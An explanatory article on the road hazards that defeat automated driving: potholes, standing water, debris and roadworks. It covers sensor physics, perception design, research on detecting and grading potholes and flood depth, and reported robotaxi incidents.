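# Potholes, standing water, debris and unmapped hazards: the road conditions that defeat automated driving

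## Which road hazards catch automated cars out, and how does such a car drive?

An automated car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate without a person's help. Some now take passengers through city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. They handle other cars, traffic lights and pedestrians well, but have more trouble with roads that are broken, flooded, littered with debris or freshly dug up.

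Robotaxis (driverless taxis) drove into floodwater in 2026. Suppose an automated car enters an underpass at night and there is water across both lanes. The water could be two centimetres deep or sixty, and its surface would look much the same. A human driver might check how much of the kerb is showing, watch the wheels of the car in front, or remember that this underpass floods every winter. The automated car has its sensor readings and a stored map that shows a dry road. Its software must use these to choose whether to drive on, slow down, stop or turn back.

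Potholes, water, debris and altered roads can defeat an automated car even when all its parts work as designed. Engineers treat this as a separate kind of danger from malfunction, with its own safety standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as its makers intended but still falls short of what the situation demands. These road hazards belong mostly under ISO 21448, so a search for a faulty part will usually find nothing.

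### Who drives, and within what limits

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual source of vocabulary. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance: the system may steer and control the speed, but a person has to supervise it throughout and counts as the driver. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* is driver assistance despite its name, since the company promises a car that drives itself "under your active supervision". In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) call such products "L2++", meaning that they do most of the driving on city streets while a person watches, ready to intervene.

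SAE International defines an automated driving system, Level 3 and above, as hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. A Level 3 system can still prompt someone in the car to take over, with at least several seconds' notice, but a Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, cannot rely on anyone to do so. The narrower sense, with no human to fall back on, is more useful for discussing road hazards, because an attentive driver may still steer round a pothole that a driver-assistance system misses, while a robotaxi that misses it will hit it. When a robotaxi cannot safely continue, it must either reach a minimal risk condition, which means a stable stopped state, or get remote assistance, in which a person at a distance supplies information or suggests a path but does not drive. The first global regulations for automated driving systems date only from June 2026, according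 to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

A Level 4 system works within limits on roads, speeds, weather and times of day set by its design, which engineers call its operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a system for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Staying within such limits is harder than defining them, because weather and roads change during a trip.

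Developers routinely exclude flooded roads from the operating limits of automated cars because current perception software cannot estimate the depth of water, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on estimating flood depth from images. But a car must still detect flooding ahead to stay within those limits.

An edge case is a situation that the designers did not expect or that the training data covered poorly. The long tail is the full set of such situations, which are individually rare but which a large fleet meets regularly. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, picked out such scenes from the driving logs of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The scenes include a flock of birds, a falling scooter, animals and furniture on the road, and construction zones. Nobody could write a rule for each of these in advance, and the next one would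 probably be something else.

### What each sensor measures

The camera is the only one of the three main sensors that captures colour, so the car relies on it for traffic lights, signs and the look of a road surface. The software has to estimate distance from the geometry of the image, because the camera does not measure it. Darkness, glare and rain all degrade the picture, though makers can do something to compensate for this. Waymo (2026) describes 17-megapixel cameras with their own cleaning systems, backed up by other sensors when the view is poor. Even in a sharp image, a dark patch on asphalt could be a hole, a repair, a shadow or a puddle.

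Lidar supplies the missing distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. It builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night. The points lie in layers with gaps between them, so only a few pulses, or none, may hit a low, distant object on the road. *AD²* (2026) lists low vertical resolution and poor detection of dark or mirror-like objects among lidar's drawbacks.

Smooth water is worse, because it acts as a mirror. Most of a lidar pulse that hits it at a shallow angle never returns to the sensor. *All Weather Perception* (2016) describes some pulses that did return, after bouncing off a wet road and hitting an object. The software assumes that a pulse travels in a straight line, so the longer path makes it place the object too far away or even below the ground.

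Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, direction and, very accurately, speed. Rain, fog and darkness hardly affect it, but its resolution is low. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that it is also less sensitive to stationary objects and prone to false detections on metal objects. *AD²* notes that wood is almost transparent to radar. A plank lying in the lane is therefore close to a worst case, because it is wooden, low and stationary.

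Because the sensors have different weaknesses, developers combine them, a step called sensor fusion. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) argues for this approach, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it indispensable. Tesla's robotaxis, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, rely on cameras alone, on the argument that enough driving data can make up for the missing sensors at a fraction of the hardware cost. Neither company is neutral, since each sells rides in the cars it is defending. Based on the physics, fusion helps most where one sensor is strong and another is weak, and least where both are weak. Both may be weak over standing water, where a camera sees reflections and a lidar gets few returns.

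### From sensor readings to a path

In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, separate modules run in sequence, each passing its results to the next. The first locates the car by matching sensor readings against a high-definition map, which records lanes, kerbs and signs in detail. A perception module then uses the readings to identify the objects around the car, their positions and speeds, and the drivable parts of the road. A prediction module forecasts what other road users will do over the next several seconds. A planning module sets the car's path and speed, and a control module converts these into steering, throttle and braking.

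In this arrangement, the planner works from the description rather than the raw sensor data, so if the description shows dry road where there is water, the planner will plan for dry road. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) identifies the way errors build up from module to module as a persistent weakness of the design.

The map can mislead in a similar way. Waymo treats its map as one more input, which helps in poor visibility and frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new. But parts of a map go out of date at different rates. *Safety4DM* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered map for cars that share data with each other and with roadside equipment. The lane layout changes about once a month, roadworks within the hour, and accidents, local weather and road conditions within a minute. A car that carries only the slowest-changing layer has to detect the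 rest itself.

The newer approach is end-to-end learning, in which a single system turns sensor data into a path or into steering and acceleration commands. All of it is trained together, so training uses errors in the final path to correct even the earliest stages. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases. In the first, the system imitates recorded human driving, which teaches it to behave well in everyday traffic. These recordings contain few rare hazards, and people react to them inconsistently, so imitation teaches the system little about them. The second phase therefore uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for safe outcomes, often in simulated rare events.

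Nebot and Berrio Perez think the early evidence that this approach can solve the long tail of rare situations is encouraging. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a more cautious assessment. It reports that hand-built modules often break down in unusual scenes, but that models that go straight from images to actions are opaque and sensitive to conditions that differ from their training data, which would include a flooded underpass.

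The two designs have become more similar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together) that interprets unusual scenes. A third component uses the output of both to produce the path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it. Waymo trains these components together. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, said that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Readers can therefore infer little from the label alone about how a car will treat a pothole.

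### Four assumptions about the road

Whatever the car's design, its software and the data behind it rely on assumptions about the road. These assumptions are useful because they are nearly always true, but each of the four hazards violates a different one.

| Hazard | Assumption it breaks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes and other holes | The road is a continuous surface | Pothole, open trench, missing manhole cover |
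| Standing water | A surface reflects the sensor's signal and shows its own shape | Flooded underpass, deep puddle |
| Debris | Objects belong to known classes | Mattress, ladder, strip of tyre tread, fallen branch |
| Closures and excavations | The road matches the map | New roadworks, closed lane, street dug up overnight |

Automated cars can miss holes because much perception software is designed to detect things that stick up. A common early step sorts lidar points into ground and objects, then removes the ground points. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a report on adapting the Autoware driving software to building sites, warns that this is not enough, since some ground is unsafe to drive on. It distinguishes positive obstacles such as rocks from negative obstacles such as holes, trenches and drop-offs, which lie below the surface.

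Water is deceptive because it looks too much like good road. *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs* (2026), a paper on mobile robots for building sites, found that wet mud and pools of wet concrete are so flat that they can pass for drivable ground in lidar data. The robots needed camera images to correct the mistake.

Debris is hard to classify. A detector trained to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no category for half a sofa. Zhou and colleagues grade obstacles by how much of the lane's width they block, from under a quarter to more than two-thirds, so the object doesn't need to be identified. This works for objects nobody anticipated, but an empty bag and a concrete block of equal width would get the same grade.

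Unlike the other hazards, closures and excavations may be detected correctly but still conflict with the stored map, so the software has to decide whether to use the sensor data or the map. The rows of the table can also overlap. A trench dug this morning is both a hole and a difference from the map, and a pothole full of rainwater has a flat surface that hides its depth.

### Three places where handling can fail

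SAE International divides the handling of any object or event into detecting it, recognising and classifying it, preparing a response and carrying out that response. An automated car may fail to sense a road hazard, sense it but misjudge it, or judge it correctly but take the wrong action.

In the underpass, a failure to sense means the software receives no usable sign of the water, or receives it too late for the car to brake.

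Misjudgement means that the data contain signs of a hazard but the system describes it wrongly, for example as a wet road or a shallow puddle. The system can also be too cautious. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, which a remote assistant then identifies as an empty bag. When a car brakes for a hazard that is not there, engineers call it phantom braking. A car can also measure a scene correctly but misjudge what it means. Waymo gives the hypothetical example of a burning vehicle ahead, where driving past is a bad idea even though the lanes beside it are clear.

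An automated car can describe a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. It may swerve round a pothole into the path of a van, or slow down for deep water and then drive in. Sometimes the right response is a matter of judgement. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, who gave the example of choosing between driving around a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He argued that a system learns such trade-offs better from human driving than from written rules.

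*Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) lists detecting potholes in shadow or on wet surfaces, grading their severity, and choosing whether to brake, swerve or carry on as separate unsolved problems. Its method starts from potholes that another system has already found, so a good result would not be evidence of progress on detection. Researchers have studied sensing more than decisions. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) observes that most work on bad weather treats it as a sensing problem and leaves its effect on later reasoning and decisions largely unexplored.

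Each kind of failure may also need a different remedy. If the car never sensed the hazard, it may need another sensor or a lower speed. If it misjudged the hazard, it may need better training data, and if it chose the wrong action, its planner may need changes. Engineers therefore have to know which failure occurred, and the car's design affects how easily they can find out. In a system like Waymo's, as Understanding AI points out, they can check whether anything is missing from the list of objects that the fusion component produced. A system that outputs only a path gives them less evidence. If it drives into standing water, the path looks the same whether the software missed the water or judged it to be two centimetres deep.

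## Why are potholes hard to see in time?

A pothole takes up very little of a camera's view until the car has almost reached it. Much of the difficulty comes from this geometry, which better software can only partly overcome.

### How much of a hole is visible

A camera is mounted at height h above the road, at horizontal distance d from the near edge of a hole that is w long in the direction of travel. Its lowest line of sight into the hole just clears the near edge. That line drops by h over the distance d, so it drops by a further hw/d while crossing the hole to the far wall. The camera can therefore see at most the top hw/d of the far wall, and nothing below that.

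A hole's apparent height is the angle between the lines of sight to its near and far edges. At long range, these lines point about h/d and h/(d + w) radians below the horizontal, so the angle between them is about hw/(d(d + w)), or roughly hw/d² when the hole is short compared with the distance. A raised object of height H has an apparent height of about H/d. Doubling the distance therefore halves the apparent height of a box on the road but cuts that of a hole to a quarter.

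A camera 1.5 metres above the road, looking at a pothole 0.6 metres long from 30 metres away, sees only the top 3 centimetres of the hole's far wall. That strip spans 0.057 degrees, or about two rows of pixels if the camera has 1,200 rows covering a 32-degree vertical view. A block 15 centimetres high at the same distance fills about eleven rows.

| Distance | Far wall visible, at most | Pixel rows filled by the hole | Pixel rows filled by a 15 cm block |
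|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 6 cm | about 8 | about 21 |
| 30 m | 3 cm | about 2 | about 11 |
| 60 m | 1.5 cm | about half a row | about 5 |

A flat patch of fresh tar 60 centimetres long would fill the same two rows of pixels, because the angle depends only on where the edges are. The software therefore cannot use size in the image to tell a hole from a stain. It has to rely on shading and texture, and two rows contain little of either.

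Depth is even harder to measure. The floor of the hole comes into view only once hw/d exceeds the depth, which happens at 18 metres for a 5-centimetre hole and at 9 metres for a 10-centimetre hole. Real potholes have ragged, sloping sides, so these distances are only a guide. But from 30 metres, a hole 5 centimetres deep and one 50 centimetres deep can show the same strip of wall.

Whether a car can spot a pothole in time depends on its speed. Suppose the software needs half a second to react and the car then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. Slowing from 50 km/h to 20 km/h takes about 34 metres, and at that range the example hole fills fewer than two rows. An emergency stop on dry road takes about 21 metres from 50 km/h and about 70 from 100 km/h, where the hole fills less than half a row. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed and the hole's angle shrinks with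 the square of distance, at high speed the hole's angle at the last moment for braking falls with roughly the fourth power of speed.

Higher camera resolution helps, but to detect the same hole at twice the range, a camera needs four times as many rows of pixels per degree, whereas for a raised block it needs only twice as many. Mounting the sensor on the roof helps in proportion to the height gained, but a car's roof doesn't add much height.

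Lidar has a similar problem. If its layers of pulses are 0.2 degrees apart and the sensor is 1.5 metres up, neighbouring layers strike the road about 2 metres apart at a range of 30 metres. A single sweep then has less than a one-in-three chance of placing a point inside a 0.6-metre hole, although the odds improve as the car moves and the layers shift along the road. A pulse that does enter the hole hits the far wall at most 3 centimetres below the surface. In practice, a hole appears as a stretch of road with no points, followed by a cluster of points at the far wall. Water can also prevent pulses from returning, so a gap alone is weak evidence of a hole.

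Off-road vehicle designers faced this problem long before robotaxi designers did. NREC's *Negative Obstacle Detection System*, a project page from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes detecting holes and ditches at the ranges such vehicles need as "nearly impossible for ladar and difficult for cameras" (ladar is an older name for lidar).

### Three ways to find a hole

The most common approach uses camera images. The software may first correct the perspective, stretching the distant part of the road so that holes there cover more of the frame, though this adds no detail. A neural network trained on labelled photographs then draws a box round each suspected pothole, and a segmentation model marks which pixels inside the box belong to the hole. The software uses those pixels to work out the hole's outline, its area in the image and its position in the lane.

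*Segment Anything*, a general-purpose model from Meta, is one option for the segmentation step. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* compared its output with 126 hand-drawn outlines. The average intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area) was 78%. The model's own estimate averaged 95%, so a planner that relied on it would overestimate the model's accuracy.

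A car would need a faster model, but the five lightweight models related to the full one that were tested in *From Cloud to Edge* (Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh, 2026) did worse. The best one's outlines overlapped the full model's by 81% on average. Changing only the outline moved between 6% and 13% of potholes into a different risk category, depending on the model. One of the five performs as well as the full model on standard image benchmarks, but those benchmarks apparently contain few objects as small and faint as a pothole.

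A pothole's outline doesn't show how deep it is. Some networks estimate depth from a single photograph, but *Pothole Risk Assessment* found that their estimates smooth potholes away. A depth sensor measured a typical drop of 17 millimetres across 95 holes. For 85% of them, the drop predicted by the model *Depth Anything v2* was no larger than the noise in the surrounding road surface, and its predictions had practically no correlation with the real depths. This is probably because these networks learn from scenes in which roads are nearly always flat.

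Measuring the road's shape directly avoids that problem. A stereo system matches points between images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates their distance from how far they shift between the images, with closer points shifting more. Lidar measures distance without this matching. In both cases, the software fits a smooth surface to the intact road and marks whatever falls below it. *Pothole Risk Assessment* applied this method to 910 potholes in a public set of depth-camera images. The potholes' median depth was 24 millimetres, while the intact road typically differed from the fitted plane by only 5 millimetres, so the holes stood out.

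Those images, however, were taken from about a metre away, and stereo error grows with the square of distance. For two cameras like those in the earlier example, mounted 30 centimetres apart, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance to a point 30 metres away by about 36 centimetres, more than half the length of the hole.

Vibration sensing can detect a pothole without a view of the road. An accelerometer in the car records the jolt when a wheel drops into the hole, as reliably in the dark as by day. But as Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh point out, a wheel has to hit the pothole first. The method can still help the next car or a repair crew.

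Wu, Chen and Liang (2026), in *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Pothole Detection via Onboard Event Screening and Federated Temporal Segmentation*, pooled vibration data from 100 vehicles. A unit in each vehicle models the background vibration as a mixture of four bell curves, which it keeps updating as the speed and surface change. When the vertical acceleration falls outside that background, the unit uploads that stretch of signal with the location, speed and time. It discards the signal from smooth road. A neural network on a server then labels each instant of the uploaded signal as normal road, manhole, speed bump or pothole. The last three are hard to tell apart because they can produce similar jolts.

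Wu and colleagues report an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The average score across the kinds of event was 0.94 when one model trained on all the data together. It fell only to 0.92 with federated learning, in which vehicles train copies of the model on their own data and share the resulting parameters. A rival network labelled 98% of instants correctly, because most instants are smooth road and easy to get right, but scored only 0.26 on whole events.

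The 0.94 does not account for potholes that the on-board units failed to detect, because Wu and colleagues built their dataset from signals the units had already picked out. Their summary of the dataset has no count of potholes, and they give no figure for the delay between a wheel hitting a hole and the server reporting it. They leave merging repeated reports from different cars and correcting GPS errors to future work.

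### Judging how bad it is

To decide whether to react to a pothole, a planner needs an estimate of its severity as well as a detection. *Pothole Risk Assessment* uses a vision-language model to estimate severity for 3,092 potholes in 1,119 dashcam scenes from South African roads. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* received an image of each pothole and its measured shape and position, then assigned the pothole to one of three classes named for depths of under 2 centimetres, 2 to 5 centimetres, and over 5 centimetres.

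Nobody had measured the depth of those potholes, so the check used 151 others whose depth a sensor had measured. The model chose the right class for 42% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.098. The model did worst on the deepest holes, where errors matter most, putting only 3 of the 41 holes deeper than 5 centimetres in the deepest class. Its ordering was roughly right, since the holes it graded as worse were deeper on average. The test images were close-ups, so the result is a better guide to the grading method than to its performance from a moving car.

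People grading the dashcam images agreed with one another more than the model agreed with them. Three volunteers who had not seen the model's grades reached an average kappa of 0.605 among themselves, while the model's agreement with their majority view was 0.139. The same model grades scored 0.321 against an earlier panel, whose members were probably influenced by a grading sheet that displayed the grades of the models under test. Agreement among people does not prove that they judged depth correctly.

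The system also takes 18 to 23 seconds per scene. A car at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds, so the system is too slow to use in driving, and its developers intend it for road surveys. Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh rebuilt it to run on a single workstation graphics processor and cut the time to 1.27 seconds, during which the car travels about 18 metres. Neither processing time includes finding the pothole.

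To reach that speed, they replaced Gemini with six small networks trained to copy its grades. On 38 potholes with an agreed human grade, the networks scored a kappa of 0.268, against 0.321 for Gemini. But the networks had learned to treat a large, detailed image of a pothole as a sign of severity. They put 138 of the 151 close-ups in the deepest class, and their agreement with the measured depths was slightly worse than chance. A fleet operator that installed new cameras would have to retrain such a grader.

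### Slow down, straddle, steer round it or take the hit

A car that has detected a pothole can slow down, straddle it, steer round it, or drive through it and accept the jolt. Straddling often takes only a small steering correction. On a standard lane 3.65 metres wide, each wheel track takes up about a fifth of the width, and the car can pass safely over a hole narrow enough to fit between the tracks. But the car must know its position in the lane to within several centimetres, and most potholes lie in the wheel tracks, where traffic loads the surface most. About 81% of those in the South African scenes did.

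Steering around a wide hole may take the car into the next lane, which has to be empty. Slowing down is usually safer, but a car that braked for every dark patch would be a hazard to the traffic behind it. If the hole is shallow, driving over it may be the best option.

Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh's system uses a language model to write warnings for drivers. Without restrictions, the model generated advice to leave the lane in 48% of scenes, although it had no information about what was in the next lane. They then limited its recommended action to six choices inside the lane: carry on, slow down, shift left, shift right, shift while slowing, or brake firmly. Advice to leave the lane fell to 6% of scenes, all of it in the free text that accompanies the chosen action. Three people rated the restricted warnings safer than those of the older Gemini-based system, at 4.18 against 3.65 out of 5.

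The restricted model recommended slowing down in 1,089 of the 1,119 scenes. Slowing down is sensible advice for a human driver, who can ignore it, but giving the same recommendation in nearly every scene hardly amounts to choosing between the options. An automated car would also have to weigh surrounding traffic and road grip, and the system has no information about either.

Depth matters more for long holes than for short ones. If we ignore tyre flex, a wheel of 33 centimetres radius crossing a hole 30 centimetres long drops less than 4 centimetres before it rests on both edges, however deep the hole is. In a hole 60 centimetres long, the wheel can drop as much as 19 centimetres. Whether the longer hole is 5 or 15 centimetres deep therefore matters a lot for planning, but the floor of the hole comes into view too late for gentle braking.

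Water in the hole blocks even that late view. In February 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove through a water-filled pothole at Lombard and Gough streets while public works staff stood beside it, according to Boing Boing's *Multiple workers required to observe single puddle in San Francisco* (2025). The local station ABC7 called the hole a sinkhole and said the cars went through at "full speed", though Boing Boing thought the fuss was absurd.

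The footage does not show whether the software missed the hole, took it for a puddle, or correctly judged that the car could cross it. *Waymo is offering to help cities fix their potholes* (Hawkins, 2026) describes what seems to be the same footage but quotes no explanation of the cars' behaviour. A Waymo spokesperson told Hawkins only that such experiences help improve the technology across the whole fleet.

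### What Waymo's pothole reports leave out

Waymo's fleet collects data that could show how well automated cars detect potholes. In April 2026 the company began a pilot with Waze, a navigation app also owned by Alphabet, to pass pothole locations to city authorities. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* reports about 500 potholes already identified across the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waze users can confirm or dispute each one.

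According to the announcement, Waymo's cars detect potholes with "perception and physical feedback systems", which cover both seeing a hole and driving into it. Hawkins reports that the cars log every pothole they "encounter", using cameras, radar, accelerometers and other sensors that register tilt and movement. Waymo originally wanted this ability so that its cars would slow down and protect the passenger and the vehicle.

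A car could slow for a pothole because its own cameras detected it, or because an earlier car had hit it and the fleet had stored the location. Waymo has not published how many of the 500 potholes its cars detected before a wheel reached them, how far away the cars were when they did, or how many potholes they missed. The company could presumably work out much of this from its logs by comparing when the cameras first flagged each pothole with when the car jolted, if it did.

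The count also doesn't include every pothole. Residents reported all of the more than 1,800 potholes that Austin's road crews filled in 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo helps City of Austin detect potholes* (2026). Waymo's cars have flagged dozens of possible potholes there since the pilot began. Each report consists of a latitude, a longitude and the side of the street, so a city crew still has to visit the site to see how deep the hole is.

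### A thin record of damage

There are few well-documented cases of potholes, sinkholes or trenches damaging automated cars. This is weak evidence of safety, because burst tyres and bent wheels rarely make the news and companies have little reason to announce them.

The clearest case involves a hole much larger than a pothole. In early August 2025, a robotaxi from Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the Chinese company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* reports that the pit was three metres deep and that the passenger was unharmed. Bystanders lowered a ladder so she could climb out.

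The geometry of holes explains little of this accident. Witnesses said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit, and a barrier one metre high would fill about 70 pixel rows at 30 metres on the example camera. Reuters confirmed the location of the videos but had no information on how the car came to be there, according to its report carried by TimesLIVE, *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China* (2025).

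## Why is standing water hard to detect and measure?

Potholes are hard to spot because they fill so little of the picture, but a flooded street can be hard to recognise even when it fills half of it, because most of what the camera records there is a reflection of something else. Water also hides the road underneath and removes many of the lidar points that would show where the surface is.

### What a camera records

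When light hits water, part of it reflects and the rest passes through, in proportions that depend on the angle. Someone looking straight down into a puddle can see the bottom, because the surface reflects only about 2% of the light. A car's camera looks at the puddle from a shallow angle, where the surface reflects far more. The Fresnel equations, which describe reflection at a smooth boundary, give these shares for still water and the example camera 1.5 metres above the road:

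| Distance to the water | Share of light the surface reflects |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 18% |
| 10 m | 40% |
| 30 m | 73% |
| 60 m | 86% |

Light from the bottom of a puddle crosses the surface on its way out and loses the same share there as light going in. At a viewing distance of 30 metres, only about a quarter of it gets through, so the asphalt looks faint even under clean water.

A puddle's reflection depends on what stands beyond the water. A line of sight that meets a puddle 30 metres away reflects upward at less than 3 degrees, rising 5 centimetres per metre. Anything taller than 5 metres that stands 100 metres past the puddle will block the sky from that part of the reflection. On open ground, a distant puddle reflects a bright strip of sky. In a city street it reflects shopfronts and parked cars upside down, and in an underpass at night it may reflect a row of ceiling lamps or nothing.

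Rankin, Matthies and Huertas (2004), in *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation*, found most of these variations in one photograph of two puddles on a dirt road. Parts of the water were bright with sky, other parts were dark with shadow, and some reflected nearby grass or distant trees. Part of the closer puddle's near edge was invisible. Sky reflections in their images were consistently bright and weakly coloured, but could be almost any hue.

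Still water can be harder to detect than rippled water. NASA's *Detection of Water Hazards for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles* (2006) shows two photographs of a Denver reservoir, one with a rippled surface and one with a still surface. Software that sorted pixels by colour labelled all the water correctly in the first, but in the second it labelled the water that reflected trees as vegetation.

Stereo cameras make a different error because they measure the distance to the reflected object. A tree's reflection appears as far away as the tree itself, and as far below the water's surface as the tree rises above it. A pothole detector that flags anything below the road plane could therefore report a six-metre pit where a puddle is two centimetres deep.

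### Missing and misplaced lidar points

Very little water is enough to disturb a lidar. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) compares a scan of a dry highway with a scan of one covered by 0.53 millimetres of water. It identifies wet roads as the main cause of missing road points in a large set of bad-weather recordings.

Their model follows a pulse into the film of water, down to the asphalt and back. If ρ is the share of light that the asphalt reflects, the share that returns is

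T_in × ρ × T_out / (1 − ρR)

where T_in and T_out are the shares that pass through the surface on the way in and out, and R is the share that the underside of the surface sends back down. The denominator adds up the repeated bounces between asphalt and surface. The simulation shifts gradually from dry to wet behaviour as the film thickens, but once the film reaches a set thickness, adding more water changes nothing. The strength of the echo in this model therefore contains no information about whether the water is 2 centimetres deep or 60. A gap in the lidar data suggests that the road is wet and smooth, which is true of every street after rain.

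Lidar pulses that bounce off more than one surface before returning add points in the wrong places. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) simulates this effect by deleting the points on any very smooth surface and adding mirror-image copies of nearby objects. Indirect returns can also help detect such surfaces. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) derives equations that locate a mirror-like surface from the time and angle at which these returns arrive. The method could reveal a wet patch that produces no direct return, but it would not measure the water's depth.

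### What other sensors add

The heavy rain that causes floods weakens radar much less than lidar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives losses in heavy rain of about 10 decibels per kilometre for car radar and 35 for a common type of lidar. On the way to an object 50 metres away and back, about 80% of a radar signal would survive, against 45% of a lidar pulse. But radar cannot penetrate standing water either, because water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies within about a millimetre, and a flat surface reflects most of the rest away from the car. *Theoretical Study on Recognition of Icy Road Surface Condition by Low-THz Frequencies* (2021) cites experiments in which radar at much higher frequencies could recognise the thickness of layers of ice or water. That would help a car judge its grip, but it falls far short of measuring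 the depth of a flooded underpass.

Polarised cameras rely on water reflecting more of the light that vibrates in some directions than in others. At 10 metres, the example camera would receive 51% of the horizontally vibrating light that reaches the surface but only 30% of the light vibrating at right angles to it. Two cameras with filters set at right angles to each other record different brightnesses for the same water, while dry asphalt looks much the same in both.

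Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, mounted a pair of polarised cameras on a car roof and detected water more than 100 metres away. On a 1.4-kilometre country-road drive, their best model found 86% of the water pixels, but only 38% of the pixels it marked as water were correct. On a drive through a car park beside roadworks, the second figure was 22%. The main cause of false alarms was wet ground, which also reflects and polarises light, and protruding objects caused others. The model's training and test images came from the same drives, so an unfamiliar road would probably be harder.

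The Fresnel equations also predict a weaker signal at long range. With unpolarised light, the gap between the two kinds of reflection falls from 21 percentage points at 10 metres to 13 at 30 metres and 7 at 60 metres. Light from the sky is polarised, which can widen or reverse the gap. Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model the viewing direction, which raised precision on the country road from 25% to 38% but made no difference in the car park, where trees blocked the sky.

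*A Multimodal Vision Sensor for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes software that finds the ground in an ordinary colour image, then marks only the strongly polarised parts of the ground as water. The system needs an extra camera to measure polarisation, partly because Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street scenes, has no label for water.

Infrared cameras can help at particular times of day. NASA says water looks very dark in short-wave infrared images, even under thick fog, but expects the method to fail at night. Thermal cameras work better after dark, when water is usually warmer than the ground around it. That contrast changes with distance because water looks darker the farther away it is, and the engineers did not fully understand why.

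### Is there water, how deep is it, and is the road intact?

A car approaching a flood needs answers to all three questions, and the sensors above mostly address the first. Even for that question, finding the edge of the water from far enough away to stop is harder than recognising a flood in a photograph. Zhou and colleagues trained vision-language models to sort road photographs into normal, flooded, snow-covered and obstructed, and the models recognised floodwater about 99% of the time. But the models only had to decide whether a photograph showed a flood, and most of the photographs came from dashcams or roadside cameras and had been picked because the hazard was visible.

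The same models chose the correct depth grade for only 77% to 79% of the flood images. The grades were under 15 centimetres, 15 to 30 centimetres, and over 30 centimetres at the deepest point. Human annotators had estimated the correct grades from the photographs, so even a perfect score would only have shown agreement with their estimates.

Shallow and deep water pose different hazards. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning* cites research in which a film of water one millimetre thick cut tyre grip by up to 61% at highway speeds. It also gives roughly 15 to 25 centimetres as the depth at which an electric car's battery is at risk of overheating. The software has to estimate depth to within several centimetres to distinguish a slippery road from one that could disable the car.

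The depth of standing water is hard to judge from its surface, because a shallow sheet and a deep pool can reflect the same buildings. As NASA notes, lidar could in principle measure the depth using pulses that reach the bottom and return, but this works only under some conditions. Muddy floodwater seen at a shallow angle is about the worst case for this method.

Most depth estimates therefore rely on objects of known size standing in the water. If a car's wheel is 65 centimetres high and the water covers 40% of it, the water is 26 centimetres deep. Early systems used traffic signs, barrels and measuring staffs. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) reports that systems shifted towards using vehicles as software became better at detecting them. It also describes a 2024 system built on GPT-4 Vision, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the true depths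 but were wrong by 25 centimetres on average. Such a system could rank floods by depth and still send a car into water too deep for it.

Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation*, reduced this kind of error by giving the model reference heights. The model first identifies the objects in the photograph and roughly estimates the depth. A small database then supplies the heights of landmarks near the apparent waterline, such as the top of a kerb, the bottom of a bumper or a pedestrian's knee, and the model reassesses how much of each is under water. On 654 photographs from New York, this reduced the average error from 15.6 to 8.8 centimetres. The reference depths came from residents' reports, so some of the remaining error may come from those reports. An error of 9 centimetres is still large, because a difference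 of 10 can determine whether a car should enter the water.

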